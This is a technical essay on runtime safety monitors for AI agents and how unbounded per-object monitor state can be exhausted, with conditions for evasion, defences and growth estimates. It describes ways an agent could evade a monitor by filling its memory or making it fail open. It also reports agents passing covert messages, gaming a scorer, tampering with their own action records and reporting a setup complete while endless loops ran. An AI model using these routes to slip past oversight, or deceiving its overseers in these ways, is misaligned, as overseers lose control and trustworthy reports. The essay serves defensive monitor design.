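# Unbounded monitor state as an attack surface: how safety monitors run out of memory and how to bound them

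## What a monitor remembers about each object

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system as it runs and checks its behaviour against a rule. The technique belongs to runtime verification, a field of computer science that examines a single execution of a system, whereas a proof would have to cover every possible execution. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) describes this narrower coverage as a trade-off, since the monitor can be very precise about the run it observes. The monitored system may be a Java program, a sensor network or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is a language model that calls tools to take actions such as reading a mailbox, editing a file or sending money.

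The *instrumentation* is a layer of code between the system and the monitor that picks out the actions that matter to the rule and passes them on in order. An *event* is one observed action with its data, such as a transfer to payee p. The *trace* is the sequence of events so far. Many events include an object's *identifier*, such as a file path or an account number.

A monitor's *verdict* on a trace is violated, satisfied or not yet decided. The third verdict is necessary because a monitor has only the beginning of a run, and many beginnings can still lead to either outcome. Bartocci and colleagues treat the other two verdicts as final, whatever events follow. They also count the monitor as part of the trusted computing base, the components that the security of everything else depends on. A monitor running out of memory is therefore a worse problem than an ordinary crash.

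### Blocking and reporting

A reporting monitor receives events after they have taken effect. It can raise an alarm or write to a log, but somebody else has to deal with the damage. A blocking monitor receives each proposed action and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, makes the same distinction between runtime verification, which observes and analyses a trace, and runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead.

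*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out the classic theory of monitors that block actions. Its monitor checks each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break the rule. Agent monitors can block a step without ending the run. In the coding agent Claude Code, for example, users can attach small programs, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook can deny a tool call before it runs, and the model then receives the reason and continues. A PostToolUse hook runs after the call, too late to prevent it.

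The timing of the analysis also matters. Offline monitoring starts after the run ends. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded agent runs through a monitor. Online monitoring happens during the run. If it is synchronous, the system waits at each event until the monitor has finished. If it is asynchronous, the system keeps running, and the monitor may detect a violation late.

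An agent must wait for a blocking monitor before every action the monitor controls, so a slow check delays the agent. If the monitor cannot return a decision, the agent either stays blocked or proceeds unchecked.

A monitor also cannot block everything. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* separates the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Schneider had already noted that a monitor cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, because it cannot stop time from passing. If an agent handles money, the monitor can refuse a transfer or a lookup of past transactions, but once a lookup has run, the monitor cannot control how many payees it returns.

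### One machine, many copies

A machine with two states is enough to check the rule "no export before login" for a system with a single user. The machine starts in the state *logged out*, and a login moves it to the state *logged in*, where it stays. An export violates the rule only if the machine is logged out. All three verdicts can occur: not yet decided at the start, violated after an early export, and satisfied after a login, since nothing that happens later can then break the rule.

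The monitor's entire memory is one bit, even after a million exports, because the only fact about the past that matters is whether a login occurred. Schneider's first example, a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, also needs only one two-valued variable. Early runtime verification mostly dealt with properties that needed only finite state. The first systems handled events that were just names, with no data attached, and finite state machines were sufficient for those, as *Monitoring Events that Carry Data* recounts (Havelund, Reger and colleagues, 2018).

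A monitor could also keep the whole trace and search it at every step. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for planning and checking an agent's tool calls, describes its monitor in roughly this way. The monitor adds the proposed call to all the tool calls committed so far and blocks that call if the extended sequence would break a rule. Taken literally, this uses memory for every call, even where one bit would be enough.

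If the system has many accounts, the rule becomes "no export from an account before a login to that account". The events become login(a) and export(a), where a is the account's identifier. One bit is no longer enough, because a login to account a1 does not permit an export from account a2. The monitor needs the same two-state machine for each account, and it must store the identifier with each machine's state to match each event to its machine. It can save memory by storing only the accounts that have had a login and treating all others as logged out, but that set still grows with the number of accounts.

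A rule of this kind, which must hold separately for each object or combination of objects, is a *per-object rule*. The usual term in the research literature is "parametric property". The record for one object or combination is a *monitor instance*. *Monitor state* is everything the monitor must keep to check future events, including all its instances.

*Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2012) gives the general method. A rule's author writes it as if only one object existed, then puts a "for each" binder in front. The monitor splits the trace into *slices*, one for each object or combination of objects, and sends each slice to its own copy of an ordinary monitor.

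One of their examples is a server that must authenticate every key before using it. Their trace runs:

authenticate(k1), authenticate(k3), use(k3), use(k2), authenticate(k2), use(k1), use(k2), use(k3)

The slice for k3 is authenticate, use, use, which follows the rule. The slice for k2 is use, authenticate, use. The monitor reports a violation at the first use of k2, and the later authentication does not undo the violation. Someone reading the unsliced trace quickly could miss this, because the server has authenticated all three keys by the end.

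### The payee rule

Two rules serve as examples from here on. The payee rule comes from the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues and has the same shape as the rule about keys. In words: an agent may transfer money only to a payee already seen in account data. As a formula of first-order temporal logic, a language for statements about data and the order of events, it reads:

□ ∀p. ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )

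- □ is "always": what follows must hold at every point of the trace.
- ∀p is "for every payee p".
- transfer(p) is the event that the agent sends money to p.
- → is "implies": if the left side holds, the right side must hold too.
- ◆ is "once": at this point of the trace or at some earlier one.
- known_payee(p) is the event that p turned up in account data.

The full formula means that at every point, for every payee p, if the agent transfers money to p, then p has already appeared in account data. Kekatos and colleagues write the same rule as the pattern of a violation, which is a transfer to p with no known_payee(p) before it. Everything inside the □ concerns the present event and the past, so a blocking monitor can decide whether to allow a transfer as soon as the agent proposes it.

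Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the rule with two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls to read its inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number as a past payee, and the money goes to that number. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted instruction to pay some difference for March. The lookup returns the same history, but the money goes to a number that appears only in the email. The monitor can't tell the runs apart from the final call alone, so it must remember the payees from the lookup.

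For this rule, the monitor stores only each payee's identifier and the fact that it has occurred. But it creates these records from lookups, not transfers. If the agent pages through ten years of transactions and then makes one payment, the monitor holds a record for every distinct counterparty in those ten years, because the agent could have paid any of them.

### UNSAFEITER, sliced by hand

The other example concerns pairs of objects. In Java, a collection is a container such as a list, and an iterator is an object that steps through a collection one element at a time. If the collection changes while an iterator is partway through it, the iterator is no longer safe to use. Java usually raises an error in this case, but does not guarantee one when several threads run at once. The rule UNSAFEITER forbids using an iterator after its collection has changed. It comes from *Garbage Collection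 for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011), a study of how to discard monitor instances that no longer matter. An agent has much the same problem if it changes a folder while working through the folder's listing.

The rule has three kinds of event. The event create(c,i) means that the program makes iterator i for collection c, update(c) means that it changes c, and next(i) means that it asks i for another element. Jin and colleagues describe the forbidden behaviour with a regular expression:

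update\* create next\* update+ next

A star means any number of repetitions, including none, and a plus means at least one. So the collection may change freely before the iterator exists, and the program may then use the iterator for a while. If the collection changes after that and the program calls next again, the pattern matches. The pattern describes bad behaviour, so a match means a violation.

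The trace to slice has four events:

update(c1), update(c2), create(c1,i1), next(i1)

The slice for a combination of objects is the sequence of events in the trace whose identifiers all belong to that combination, with the identifiers removed. For the pair (c1,i1), the events update(c1), create(c1,i1) and next(i1) give the slice update, create, next. The event update(c2) is excluded because c2 is a different collection. The slice for c1 alone contains only update, because create(c1,i1) also carries i1, which is outside the combination.

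| Monitor instance | Events it receives | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | update | not yet decided |
| c2 | update | not yet decided |
| i1 | next | satisfied: the pattern cannot begin with next |
| (c1,i1) | update, create, next | not yet decided |
| (c2,i1) | update, next | satisfied: next came without a create |

(In the printed example of Jin and colleagues the slice for (c1,i1) lacks its create event. Their own definition puts it in.)

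Suppose the program now runs update(c1) and then next(i1). The slice for (c1,i1) becomes update, create, next, update, next, which matches the pattern, so the monitor reports a violation. If the program had updated c2 instead, the same call to next would have been harmless. A monitor with one shared machine for all collections and iterators could not distinguish the two cases.

For each instance, the monitor stores only how far the slice has advanced through the pattern, not the slice itself. The slice may have no iterator yet, an iterator in use, or a collection that has changed since. Two more values cover the finished cases, a violation and no violation possible. Five values fit into three bits, so in this rule, too, the number of records affects memory use far more than their contents do.

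When an event arrives, the basic algorithm joins its identifiers with every compatible combination already on record and creates any missing instances. Each new instance starts from the position of the most specific existing record that fits it. For example, the instance for (c1,i1) starts from the position of the record for c1, which is why the monitor needs a record for a collection that has no iterator yet.

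The same procedure explains the last row of the table, which pairs i1 with c2 even though the program never made an iterator for c2. The algorithm adds this pair because next(i1) doesn't specify a collection. After four events, the monitor holds five records for three objects. More records also mean more work per event, since the monitor must process every update(c1) in each instance that contains c1.

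### An old assumption about memory

Schneider considered whether such a monitor might need too much memory, since his theory allows machines with infinitely many states and real computers have finite storage. He concluded that this was "not, in practice, a limitation", because the security policies of real systems seemed to need only modest storage and he saw no reason to expect more specialised policies to differ. Yet his own model of access control keeps three sets (users, objects and users' rights to objects), which grow when an ordinary operation creates an object.

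Later work on per-object rules makes the assumption hard to keep. Roşu and Chen write of a "potentially huge or even unlimited number of parameter bindings", and Jin and colleagues counted 1.9 million monitor instances for UNSAFEITER in a single Java benchmark, which was not written to attack the monitor. An AI agent opens files, looks up payees and starts sub-agents as its task seems to require, or in response to text planted in its inbox. In Claude Code the same hooks run inside sub-agents and receive the sub-agent's identifier with each tool call, so even delegating work can give a monitor new objects to track. If the monitored agent decides how many objects exist, it may also decide how much memory the monitor needs.

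## Judging whether the monitored agent could exhaust the monitor

Filling a monitor's memory does not by itself get an agent past a rule. The monitor may delete old records in time, or block everything once it stops working, and then the agent has gained nothing. Creating objects becomes a way to evade the monitor only if five conditions hold together:

1. The agent controls how many identifiers appear.
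2. Creating an object costs the agent less than storing its record costs the monitor.
3. The monitor does not reclaim the records.
4. When the monitor fails, actions still go ahead.
5. The agent can take a harmful action before the monitor recovers.

The answers can differ between two rules in the same monitor, so it is worth going through the list once for each rule.

An agent can control identifiers indirectly. Under the payee rule, it cannot invent past payees, but it decides how much of the transaction history to look up. In *Quine* (2026), the agent has direct control because it starts every sub-agent itself, as an operating-system process with its own process number. An agent that can reach only ten named accounts has no such control under a rule about accounts.

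An agent can exhaust the monitor only if the monitor runs out of memory before the agent runs out of tool calls, time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If a record takes 500 bytes and the monitor's state budget, the most memory it may use, is one gigabyte, the monitor can hold two million records. An agent that needed a separate tool call for each object would probably reach its own limits long before that. But a single call can unpack an archive of ten thousand files or return a thousand payees. Rules about pairs can fill memory even faster, because one new iterator can add a record for every collection the monitor already stores.

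Whether the monitor can delete records depends on the rule it enforces. The monitor can delete an iterator's records once the program can no longer use that iterator, but it has to keep a payee's records indefinitely because the agent might pay that payee at any time.

A monitor that cannot give a verdict can fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which blocks it. If it fails closed, an agent that exhausts it only halts its own work. An outsider might want that outage, but the rule still holds. A monitor that deletes records when it runs short of memory can also fail one record at a time. If it deletes a payee's record, it will later block a legitimate payment to that payee. If it deletes the record for a collection and its iterator, it may miss a violation. The same shortage can therefore make the monitor fail closed under one rule and open under another, without anybody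 having chosen either.

Recovery time matters because a failed monitor may be back within seconds, and the agent would need to act before then. But a monitor that restarts without its records looks healthy and can still miss any violation that began before the restart.

Each kind of defence removes one of the conditions:

| Kind of defence | Condition it removes |
|---|---|
| A quota on the objects an agent may create | The agent controls how many identifiers appear |
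| A rule that needs no separate record for each object | Creating an object is cheaper than storing its record |
| Deleting records that can no longer affect a verdict | The monitor does not reclaim the records |
| Blocking actions when the monitor cannot answer | Actions go ahead when the monitor fails |
| Holding back high-risk actions until the monitor has restarted with its records | A harmful action can come before recovery |

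The evasion needs all five conditions, so a defence that reliably removes one of them is enough to stop it. The table omits a hard cap on the monitor's memory because a cap alone removes none of the conditions. It keeps the machine from running out of memory, but the monitor still has to do something when it reaches the cap.

### Attacks on the Bro network monitor

Network security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. Paxson's *Bro*, a paper first published in 1998, describes a program that watched a research laboratory's internet link for intruders. Paxson assumed that attackers would eventually know the monitor's techniques, have its source code, and use both against it. He expected only the rules each site writes for itself to stay secret.

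He sorts attacks on the monitor into three classes. In an overload attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the monitor can process, so it loses some of the data it needs to detect an intrusion. In a crash attack, the attacker stops the monitor by triggering a programming error or by using up its memory or disk space. In a subterfuge attack, the monitor keeps running but misreads the traffic, because the attacker has found something that the monitor and the receiving computer interpret differently. Subterfuge is the hardest to notice because a successful attempt leaves no trace.

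In this scheme, exhausting a monitor with new objects is a crash attack, or an overload attack if the growing number of records only makes the monitor too slow. In a crash attack, the attacker first brings the monitor down and then carries out the intrusion it would have caught. An overload attack follows the same two steps, but the attacker cannot be sure that the monitor has lost enough data to miss the intrusion. Paxson therefore advised leaving outsiders in doubt about the monitor's capacity and usual load. That advice is less useful for a blocking monitor, which answers every proposed action and so shows the agent whether the monitor is still working.

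Paxson points out that a monitor can run out of memory even without a leak, a fault in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Bro needs a record of each open connection to make sense of the next packet on it, so it must keep state for all active traffic, and anyone who can generate traffic can make that state grow. A monitor of the payee rule also needs every record it has, so it too can run out of memory without having a bug to fix.

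Memory was a problem at the laboratory even without an attack. The site made about 1.2 million connections on a typical day, and the operators restarted Bro from time to time, partly to free the memory that long-dormant connections occupied. Each restart erased all of Bro's state, including its record of suspicious activity it had been monitoring especially closely. Paxson listed this as a defect to fix.

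Bro also differs from a blocking agent monitor because it listened passively, so traffic kept flowing whenever it failed. Paxson gave it a watchdog timer and a fallback recorder, which preserved evidence of an intrusion but could not prevent one. Someone who builds a monitor into an agent's tool calls can instead choose to stop the agent when the monitor fails.

### Outsiders, training and accidents

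Paxson warned against assuming that a burst of traffic is unlikely to coincide with a break-in. That assumption fails if somebody arranges for the two to happen together. An agent might exhaust its monitor because an outsider steered it, because training rewarded the behaviour, or by accident. These causes differ mainly in whether anything connects the exhaustion to a later harmful action.

An outsider can steer an agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The outsider then plans both phases, and the agent carries them out. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against rules about the whole run. In its threat model, the outsider controls any document the agent reads, so the agent is treated as untrusted.

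Outsiders can sometimes drive up an owner's storage use through ordinary requests. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. One researcher, who owned neither of the agents involved, told two of them to reply to each other's messages. They were still doing so at least nine days later, and one had scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Another researcher asked two agents to remember their conversations. Each agent kept a file that grew with every exchange, and the owner was not told. About ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each then disabled the mail server. None of these tests involved a monitor.

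A model could learn to exhaust its monitor through reward hacking, without any outsider's involvement. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without achieving what the developers wanted the score to measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, each attempt (an *episode*) receives a score, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring episodes more likely. Training can therefore only strengthen behaviour that occurs in some episode. For a model to learn to exhaust a monitor this way, the monitor would have to run during training with a memory limit that an episode could reach. Some episodes would have to reach that limit by chance, perhaps because a task involved many files, and score higher than the rest. They could score higher if the monitor had been blocking a shortcut that raised the score and its failure let the model take that shortcut.

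A developer can break this chain with little effort. If the monitor fails closed in training, episodes in which it fails will usually score lower, and training will discourage whatever led to the failures. If the developer discards those episodes instead, the model learns nothing from them.

An incident in July 2026 suggests a less direct route, which would not depend on lucky failures. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a hacking test at OpenAI that ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages by creating directories in a shared software cache. They left over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had received impossible tasks, and for much of their joint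 effort they worked on ways to fool the automated scorer. METR also found that some agents tampered with the records of their own actions.

These agents actively looked for weaknesses by reasoning about how the scorer probably worked and running experiments to find out. They were partly wrong, since OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried them most. A model that tends to work against any system that scores it might also work against a monitor, even if it had never seen a monitor fail. This is speculation for now, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the agents targeted the scorer, not a monitor's memory.

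The numbers are still useful for sizing a monitor. The raw data from the main message board came to about 1.2 million entries, the same order of magnitude as the instance count in Jin and colleagues' Java benchmark. The agents needed only permission to install software packages.

Accidents are the best documented cause. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and 19 of the loops could also add to the agent's message history or other stored state on every round. In one NVIDIA project, for example, the program responds to an empty answer from the model by adding a corrective message and trying again, with no cap on attempts. Hou and colleagues also consider how an outsider could exploit such a loop, using a document or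 support ticket to keep it going.

Other cases involve objects that a monitor might well track:

- Li and colleagues found that an agent using NVIDIA's packaged instructions kept resubmitting computing jobs after failed evaluations, because nothing in the instructions limited retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.
- Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that responded to a simple monitoring request with two background scripts, both of them endless loops, and then announced that the setup was complete.
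- In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competing for a shared job queue flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.
- A user of Claude Code, shivankaul, in *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, found that the tool had started thousands of processes and used up the machine's limit. The cause was a bug in the software around the model, not a choice by the model.

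The Claude Code case matters for monitors that start a new process for each check, because they could not start on a machine that has reached its process limit. A monitor can therefore run out of a resource it shares with the agent even while its own records are small.

When the monitor runs out of memory by accident, no harmful action has been planned to coincide with the failure. The risk therefore depends on how often the agent happens to attempt something the monitor would have blocked. A short outage will probably pass without harm if the agent rarely does so, but an accidental failure can be enough to let a forbidden action through if the agent is already working towards one for some other reason.

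### No known case aimed at a monitor's memory

No published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an agent creating objects in bulk to exhaust a monitor. Such a case would be easy to miss in the long system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The absence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack requires a monitor that keeps a record for each object, and many agent monitors do not. Li and colleagues note that several existing systems judge each tool call separately and lack the memory needed to enforce rules that depend on earlier events.

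The closest published attack targets a monitor's computing time. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text can make a guardrail, a monitor that is itself a language model, use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. The attack requires no new objects, so a quota on objects would not help. In the paper's tests, limiting the tokens per check meant that the guardrail had to either let unsafe actions through or refuse legitimate ones. A monitor that reaches a memory limit has the same two options.

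### How serious the threat is

There is a good case that exhaustion is a minor threat. Creating files or processes in bulk is easy to notice. An agent that makes two million files in an hour will show up on any chart of disk activity, and the runaway processes in the Claude Code case severely slowed the whole machine. Quotas are also easy to add. LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and other popular agent toolkits include limits on turns or iterations. Hou and colleagues confirmed unlimited loops in only 0.7% of the projects they scanned, although their tool does miss some. An agent trying to evade its monitor would probably find easier ways. Ordinary work does not seem to strain monitors much either, since Li and colleagues found that the time needed to check a run stayed stable as runs got longer.

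However, growth need not be fast to exhaust the monitor. An agent could fill the monitor with room for two million records in 30 days by creating fewer than one object per second. The laboratory that ran Bro averaged about 14 new connections per second on a typical day. A coding agent that installs packages and builds software may legitimately create files at a similar rate. The stable checking times were measured on ordinary benchmark tasks, so they are weak evidence about an agent that keeps adding new objects for weeks.

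Past cases of slow or gradual activity are not reassuring. The two agents that replied to each other for nine days used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day, and the owner did not step in for more than a week. According to OpenAI's account, which METR cites, agents at OpenAI had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear when staff first noticed the boards, but they evidently continued after that.

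Human approval is a weak safeguard against activity that looks routine. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but a person who says yes that often is unlikely to object to one more file. Operators also can't count on other agents to report such activity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's review of the 2026 incidents, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop the group at OpenAI.

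Quotas are an easy defense only if they are placed correctly and limit the right resource. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 loops, none of which had a strong limit, even though the toolkits offer one. Developers had left the limits out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place, such as on an inner step when the loop ran outside it. Even a correctly placed turn limit may not protect a monitor's memory, because it doesn't limit how many objects the monitor stores. For example, an agent limited to 50 turns can still look up ten years of payees.

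On this evidence, an agent today is most likely to exhaust its monitor by accident. Deliberate exhaustion is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it. Much of the disagreement about the threat depends on what the operator measures. An alarm on the rate of new objects will catch a runaway loop but miss slow growth, while an alarm on the total number of records the monitor holds will catch both.

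## Estimating how fast memory and checking time grow

The number of records a new object adds to a monitor depends on the monitor's algorithm. The basic algorithm for per-object rules comes from Roşu and Chen, and Jin and colleagues build on the same version. The algorithm is short, and the formulas for memory growth follow from it.

### The basic algorithm

The monitor keeps a table with one row for each known combination of objects. A row holds the current state of that combination's monitor instance and its verdict. In plain words, with θ for the identifiers in an event:

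```
1  start the table with one row: the empty combination, in the starting state
2  for each event e with identifiers θ, in order:
3      for each combination θ' that results from joining θ with a compatible row:
4          state of θ'   := state of the most specific row inside θ', moved on by e
5          verdict of θ' := the verdict for that state
6      add every new θ' to the table
```

The empty combination in line 1 names no objects. Its row supplies the starting state for objects that have not appeared before.

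Line 3 joins compatible combinations. Two combinations are compatible unless they contain different objects of the same kind, so c1 joins with i1 to give (c1,i1), but c1 does not join with c2. Every combination is compatible with the empty one, so the results always include the event's own identifiers.

If θ' already has a row, that row is the most specific one inside θ', and line 4 uses the event to update its state. Otherwise, line 4 creates a new instance, copies the state of the most specific row inside θ', and then processes the event. Roşu and Chen prove that these updates do not interfere with one another, so a monitor can run them in any order, or in parallel on one shared table.

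A real monitor would raise an alarm or block an action at line 5. Line 6 adds the new rows, and no line removes rows.

The next table runs the algorithm on the earlier UNSAFEITER trace, with two more events at the end.

| Event | New instances, and the row each one copies | Existing instances it advances | Instances held |
|---|---|---|---|
| update(c1) | c1, from the empty row | none | 1 |
| update(c2) | c2, from the empty row | none | 2 |
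| create(c1,i1) | (c1,i1), from c1 | none | 3 |
| next(i1) | i1, from the empty row; (c2,i1), from c2 | (c1,i1) | 5 |
| create(c2,i2) | (c2,i2), from c2 | none | 6 |
| next(i2) | i2, from the empty row; (c1,i2), from c1 | (c2,i2) | 8 |

After six events the monitor holds eight instances for four objects, not counting the empty row. Two of the eight, (c2,i1) and (c1,i2), pair an iterator with a collection it does not belong to.

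### Counting the instances

A rule about one kind of object needs one instance per object, so n payees cost n instances. A rule about two kinds, with n collections and m iterators, can need one instance for each collection, one for each iterator and one for each pair:

n + m + n × m = (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1

For large numbers the product n × m dominates. With two collections and two iterators, the formula gives the eight instances in the table. For k kinds of object the maximum is:

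(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (nₖ + 1) − 1

Each combination contains one object of a given kind or none, which explains the "+ 1" in every bracket. The "− 1" excludes the empty combination. Roşu and Chen also discuss a rule about maps, collections derived from them, and iterators over those collections. A hundred of each could produce 1,030,300 instances.

The monitor reaches these upper limits only if objects of different kinds can appear in separate events, as in update(c) and next(i). If every event names a complete pair, such as a transfer from account a to payee p, the monitor stores only the pairs that have occurred, so it never holds more pairs than there have been events.

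Many of the possible pairs are also useless. Each iterator belongs to one collection, so m iterators give only m pairs that could violate the rule. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) describes two refinements that avoid creating useless instances. Algorithm C+ creates instances only at a *creation event*, such as create(c,i), which must occur before any violation is possible. Algorithm D analyses the rule to find which objects an instance must already involve when an event arrives if a violation is still possible. It skips instances that fail this test, so next(i1) would no longer create (c2,i1). For rules about a single object, algorithm D's extra bookkeeping can add more overhead than it removes.

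Refinements of this sort help less when any pair can occur. Another of Roşu and Chen's rules lets a client use a resource only if both have authenticated within the same procedure. With 1,000 clients and 1,000 resources, the basic algorithm builds a million pairs. Because the two authentications are independent, a monitor could instead store them in two tables with 2,000 records in total, and look up one record in each when a client uses a resource. It is worth checking whether a rule about pairs can be split this way before buying memory for it.

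### Why Roşu and Chen call the problem inherent

The basic algorithm searches the whole table at every event. Roşu and Chen's optimised version, algorithm C, adds a second table that lists, for each combination, the larger combinations containing it. If the monitor already has a row for the event's identifiers, it can go straight to the instances it must update. If not, it still has to look for compatible combinations, and it may have to check every recorded combination and find most of them incompatible.

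The estimated worst-case time to process one event is k × l. The factor k is 2 to the power of the number of identifiers in the event, so it is at most 4 for a rule about pairs. The factor l is the number of incompatible combinations in the trace so far, which has no limit. A new object therefore takes longer to process than one the monitor has already seen, and an agent exhausts a monitor by producing new objects.

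Roşu and Chen conclude that monitoring some traces gets "incrementally slower (with no upper bound)" until the monitor runs out of resources. They also say that nothing fundamental can be done about it. Their example is the rule about authenticating keys. When a use event arrives, the monitor has to tell whether that key was authenticated earlier, so it must have stored every authenticated key, and the number of keys has no limit. The same goes for the payee rule. (Formal proofs that some rules need growing memory under any algorithm belong to the choice of rules, in the next section.)

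The example supports the claim about memory better than the claim about time. Each event identifies one key, and a hash table computes a record's location from its identifier, so it finds one key among millions about as quickly as one among hundreds. Roşu and Chen's own tools skip the search for compatible combinations when the creation event identifies every object in the rule. Memory therefore has to grow for the key rule and the payee rule, but the time per check can stay nearly constant.

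They also assume that the monitor has no information about how the monitored program behaves. When it does, they suggest analysing the program in advance to remove unnecessary monitoring, or even to prove that the rule always holds. Nobody can analyse a language model's choices in that way, but its tools are ordinary software. If the payment tool accepts only 50 registered payees, the monitor of the payee rule needs at most 50 records, whatever the agent does.

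### How long a budget lasts

Dividing the state budget by the rate at which records use it up gives the time until it runs out:

time = budget ÷ (bytes per instance × new identifiers per second × instances per new identifier)

If an instance takes 200 bytes, a budget of 8 GB has room for 40 million instances. The state itself fits into three bits, but the record is larger because it also has to hold the instance's identifiers and its links to other tables.

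| What the agent's activity adds | New instances per second | Time until 8 GB is full |
|---|---|---|
| 14 new identifiers a second, one instance each | 14 | 33 days |
| 500 new identifiers a second, one instance each | 500 | 22 hours |
| 500 new identifiers a second, each pairing with 1,000 existing objects | 500,000 | 80 seconds |
| 250 new collections and 250 new iterators a second, all pairing with each other | rises constantly | 25 seconds |

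The laboratory that ran Bro averaged 14 new connections a second. New identifiers arrive at the same rate in the second and third cases, and the difference between 22 hours and 80 seconds comes entirely from the form of the rule.

In the last case, the monitor starts empty and stores every possible pair. After t seconds it holds 250t × 250t = 62,500t² pairs, which passes 40 million at about 25 seconds. By then the program has created fewer than 13,000 objects, so a quota of 13,000 would not protect the monitor under this rule, even though it would look strict to most operators.

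Quadratic growth also leaves less time to react. If an alarm sounds when half the budget is used, an operator has about 11 hours left at 500 single instances a second. In the last case, the operator has about seven seconds, so only an automatic response could be fast enough.

Under the payee rule, memory grows with the number of distinct payees that lookups return. If each lookup returned 1,000 payees the monitor had never seen, 40,000 lookups would fill the budget, which would take 11 hours at one lookup per second. Payees already on record take no extra memory, so the real limit may well be the number of counterparties in the bank's data.

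The number of bytes per instance may also depend on the agent. A file path on Linux can be about 4,000 bytes long. If the monitor stores whole paths, an agent that uses very long ones can fill the same memory budget about twenty times faster. A monitor can avoid this by storing a short, fixed-length hash of each path.

### Time per event

Memory and time need separate estimates because a monitor can run short of either first. Roşu and Chen report an example from the Java benchmark bloat, which used 4.9 MB without monitoring. When the monitoring tool Tracematches checked UNSAFEITER, the benchmark used 7.7 MB but ran about 192 times slower. With their own tool, JavaMOP, it used 147 MB and took less than seven times as long as normal.

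Agent monitors can check a single event very quickly. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured this time in microseconds, excluding model calls and network traffic. The study replayed every trace 1,000 times and obtained 65,000 measurements for each suite of test missions, so each suite contained only 65 events. The result is a good baseline for a monitor that stores little state, but it cannot show how long a check takes once the monitor holds a million instances.

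Events take longer to check when many instances share an object. Under UNSAFEITER, next(i1) affects only instances that contain i1, and a refined monitor has just one. But update(c1) changes the state of every instance that contains c1. If a program has opened 100,000 iterators over one collection, the monitor has to advance 100,000 instances for a single update.

If each instance takes one microsecond to advance and the monitor must answer within 100 milliseconds, updating 100,000 instances uses all the available time. Those instances take up only 20 MB, or 0.25% of the 8 GB budget, and at 500 new iterators a second they would accumulate in less than three and a half minutes. A memory alarm would not go off, but the agent would be either waiting for the monitor or acting without a verdict.

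Events without an object identifier are the worst case, because each one belongs to every slice and so updates every instance the monitor holds. Some of Roşu and Chen's rules include such events, which mark the beginning and end of a procedure. A rule for an agent might have similar events, such as "new task started" or "user logged out".

Average times can hide this problem. If updates to a shared collection are rare, the mean time per event will stay low even if one event in ten thousand misses the deadline. Anyone evaluating a monitor should ask how long the slowest events took and how many instances the monitor held when they occurred.

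A hand-written monitor can sometimes avoid the mass update. For UNSAFEITER, it could store a counter with each collection and increment it at every update. Each iterator's record would hold the identity of its collection and the counter's value when the iterator was made. When next(i) arrives, the monitor compares the recorded value with the collection's current counter and reports a violation if they differ. Each update then changes only one number, however many iterators exist. Java's standard collections use much the same method in their own check for this error. The method depends on the particular rule, though, so an algorithm that accepts any rule cannot rely on it.

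### What indexing trees save

A monitor has to find the right instances before it can update them. Jin and colleagues describe this as one of the most important and computationally demanding tasks in a general monitoring system. Their solution is the *indexing tree*, a lookup table with one level for each kind of object in the event.

UNSAFEITER needs three such trees because its events carry three different sets of identifiers. When update(c2) arrives, the monitor looks up c2 in the tree for collections and finds the set of instances that contain c2. When next(i1) arrives, it uses the tree for iterators. For create(c1,i1), it uses the tree for pairs, looking up c1 at the first level and i1 at the second.

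This avoids searching through unrelated instances, but an event must still update every instance it affects. If a collection has 100,000 iterators, an event that affects all of them still requires 100,000 updates. The number of instances in memory also stays the same. The trees take up additional memory, and several of them may refer to the same instance.

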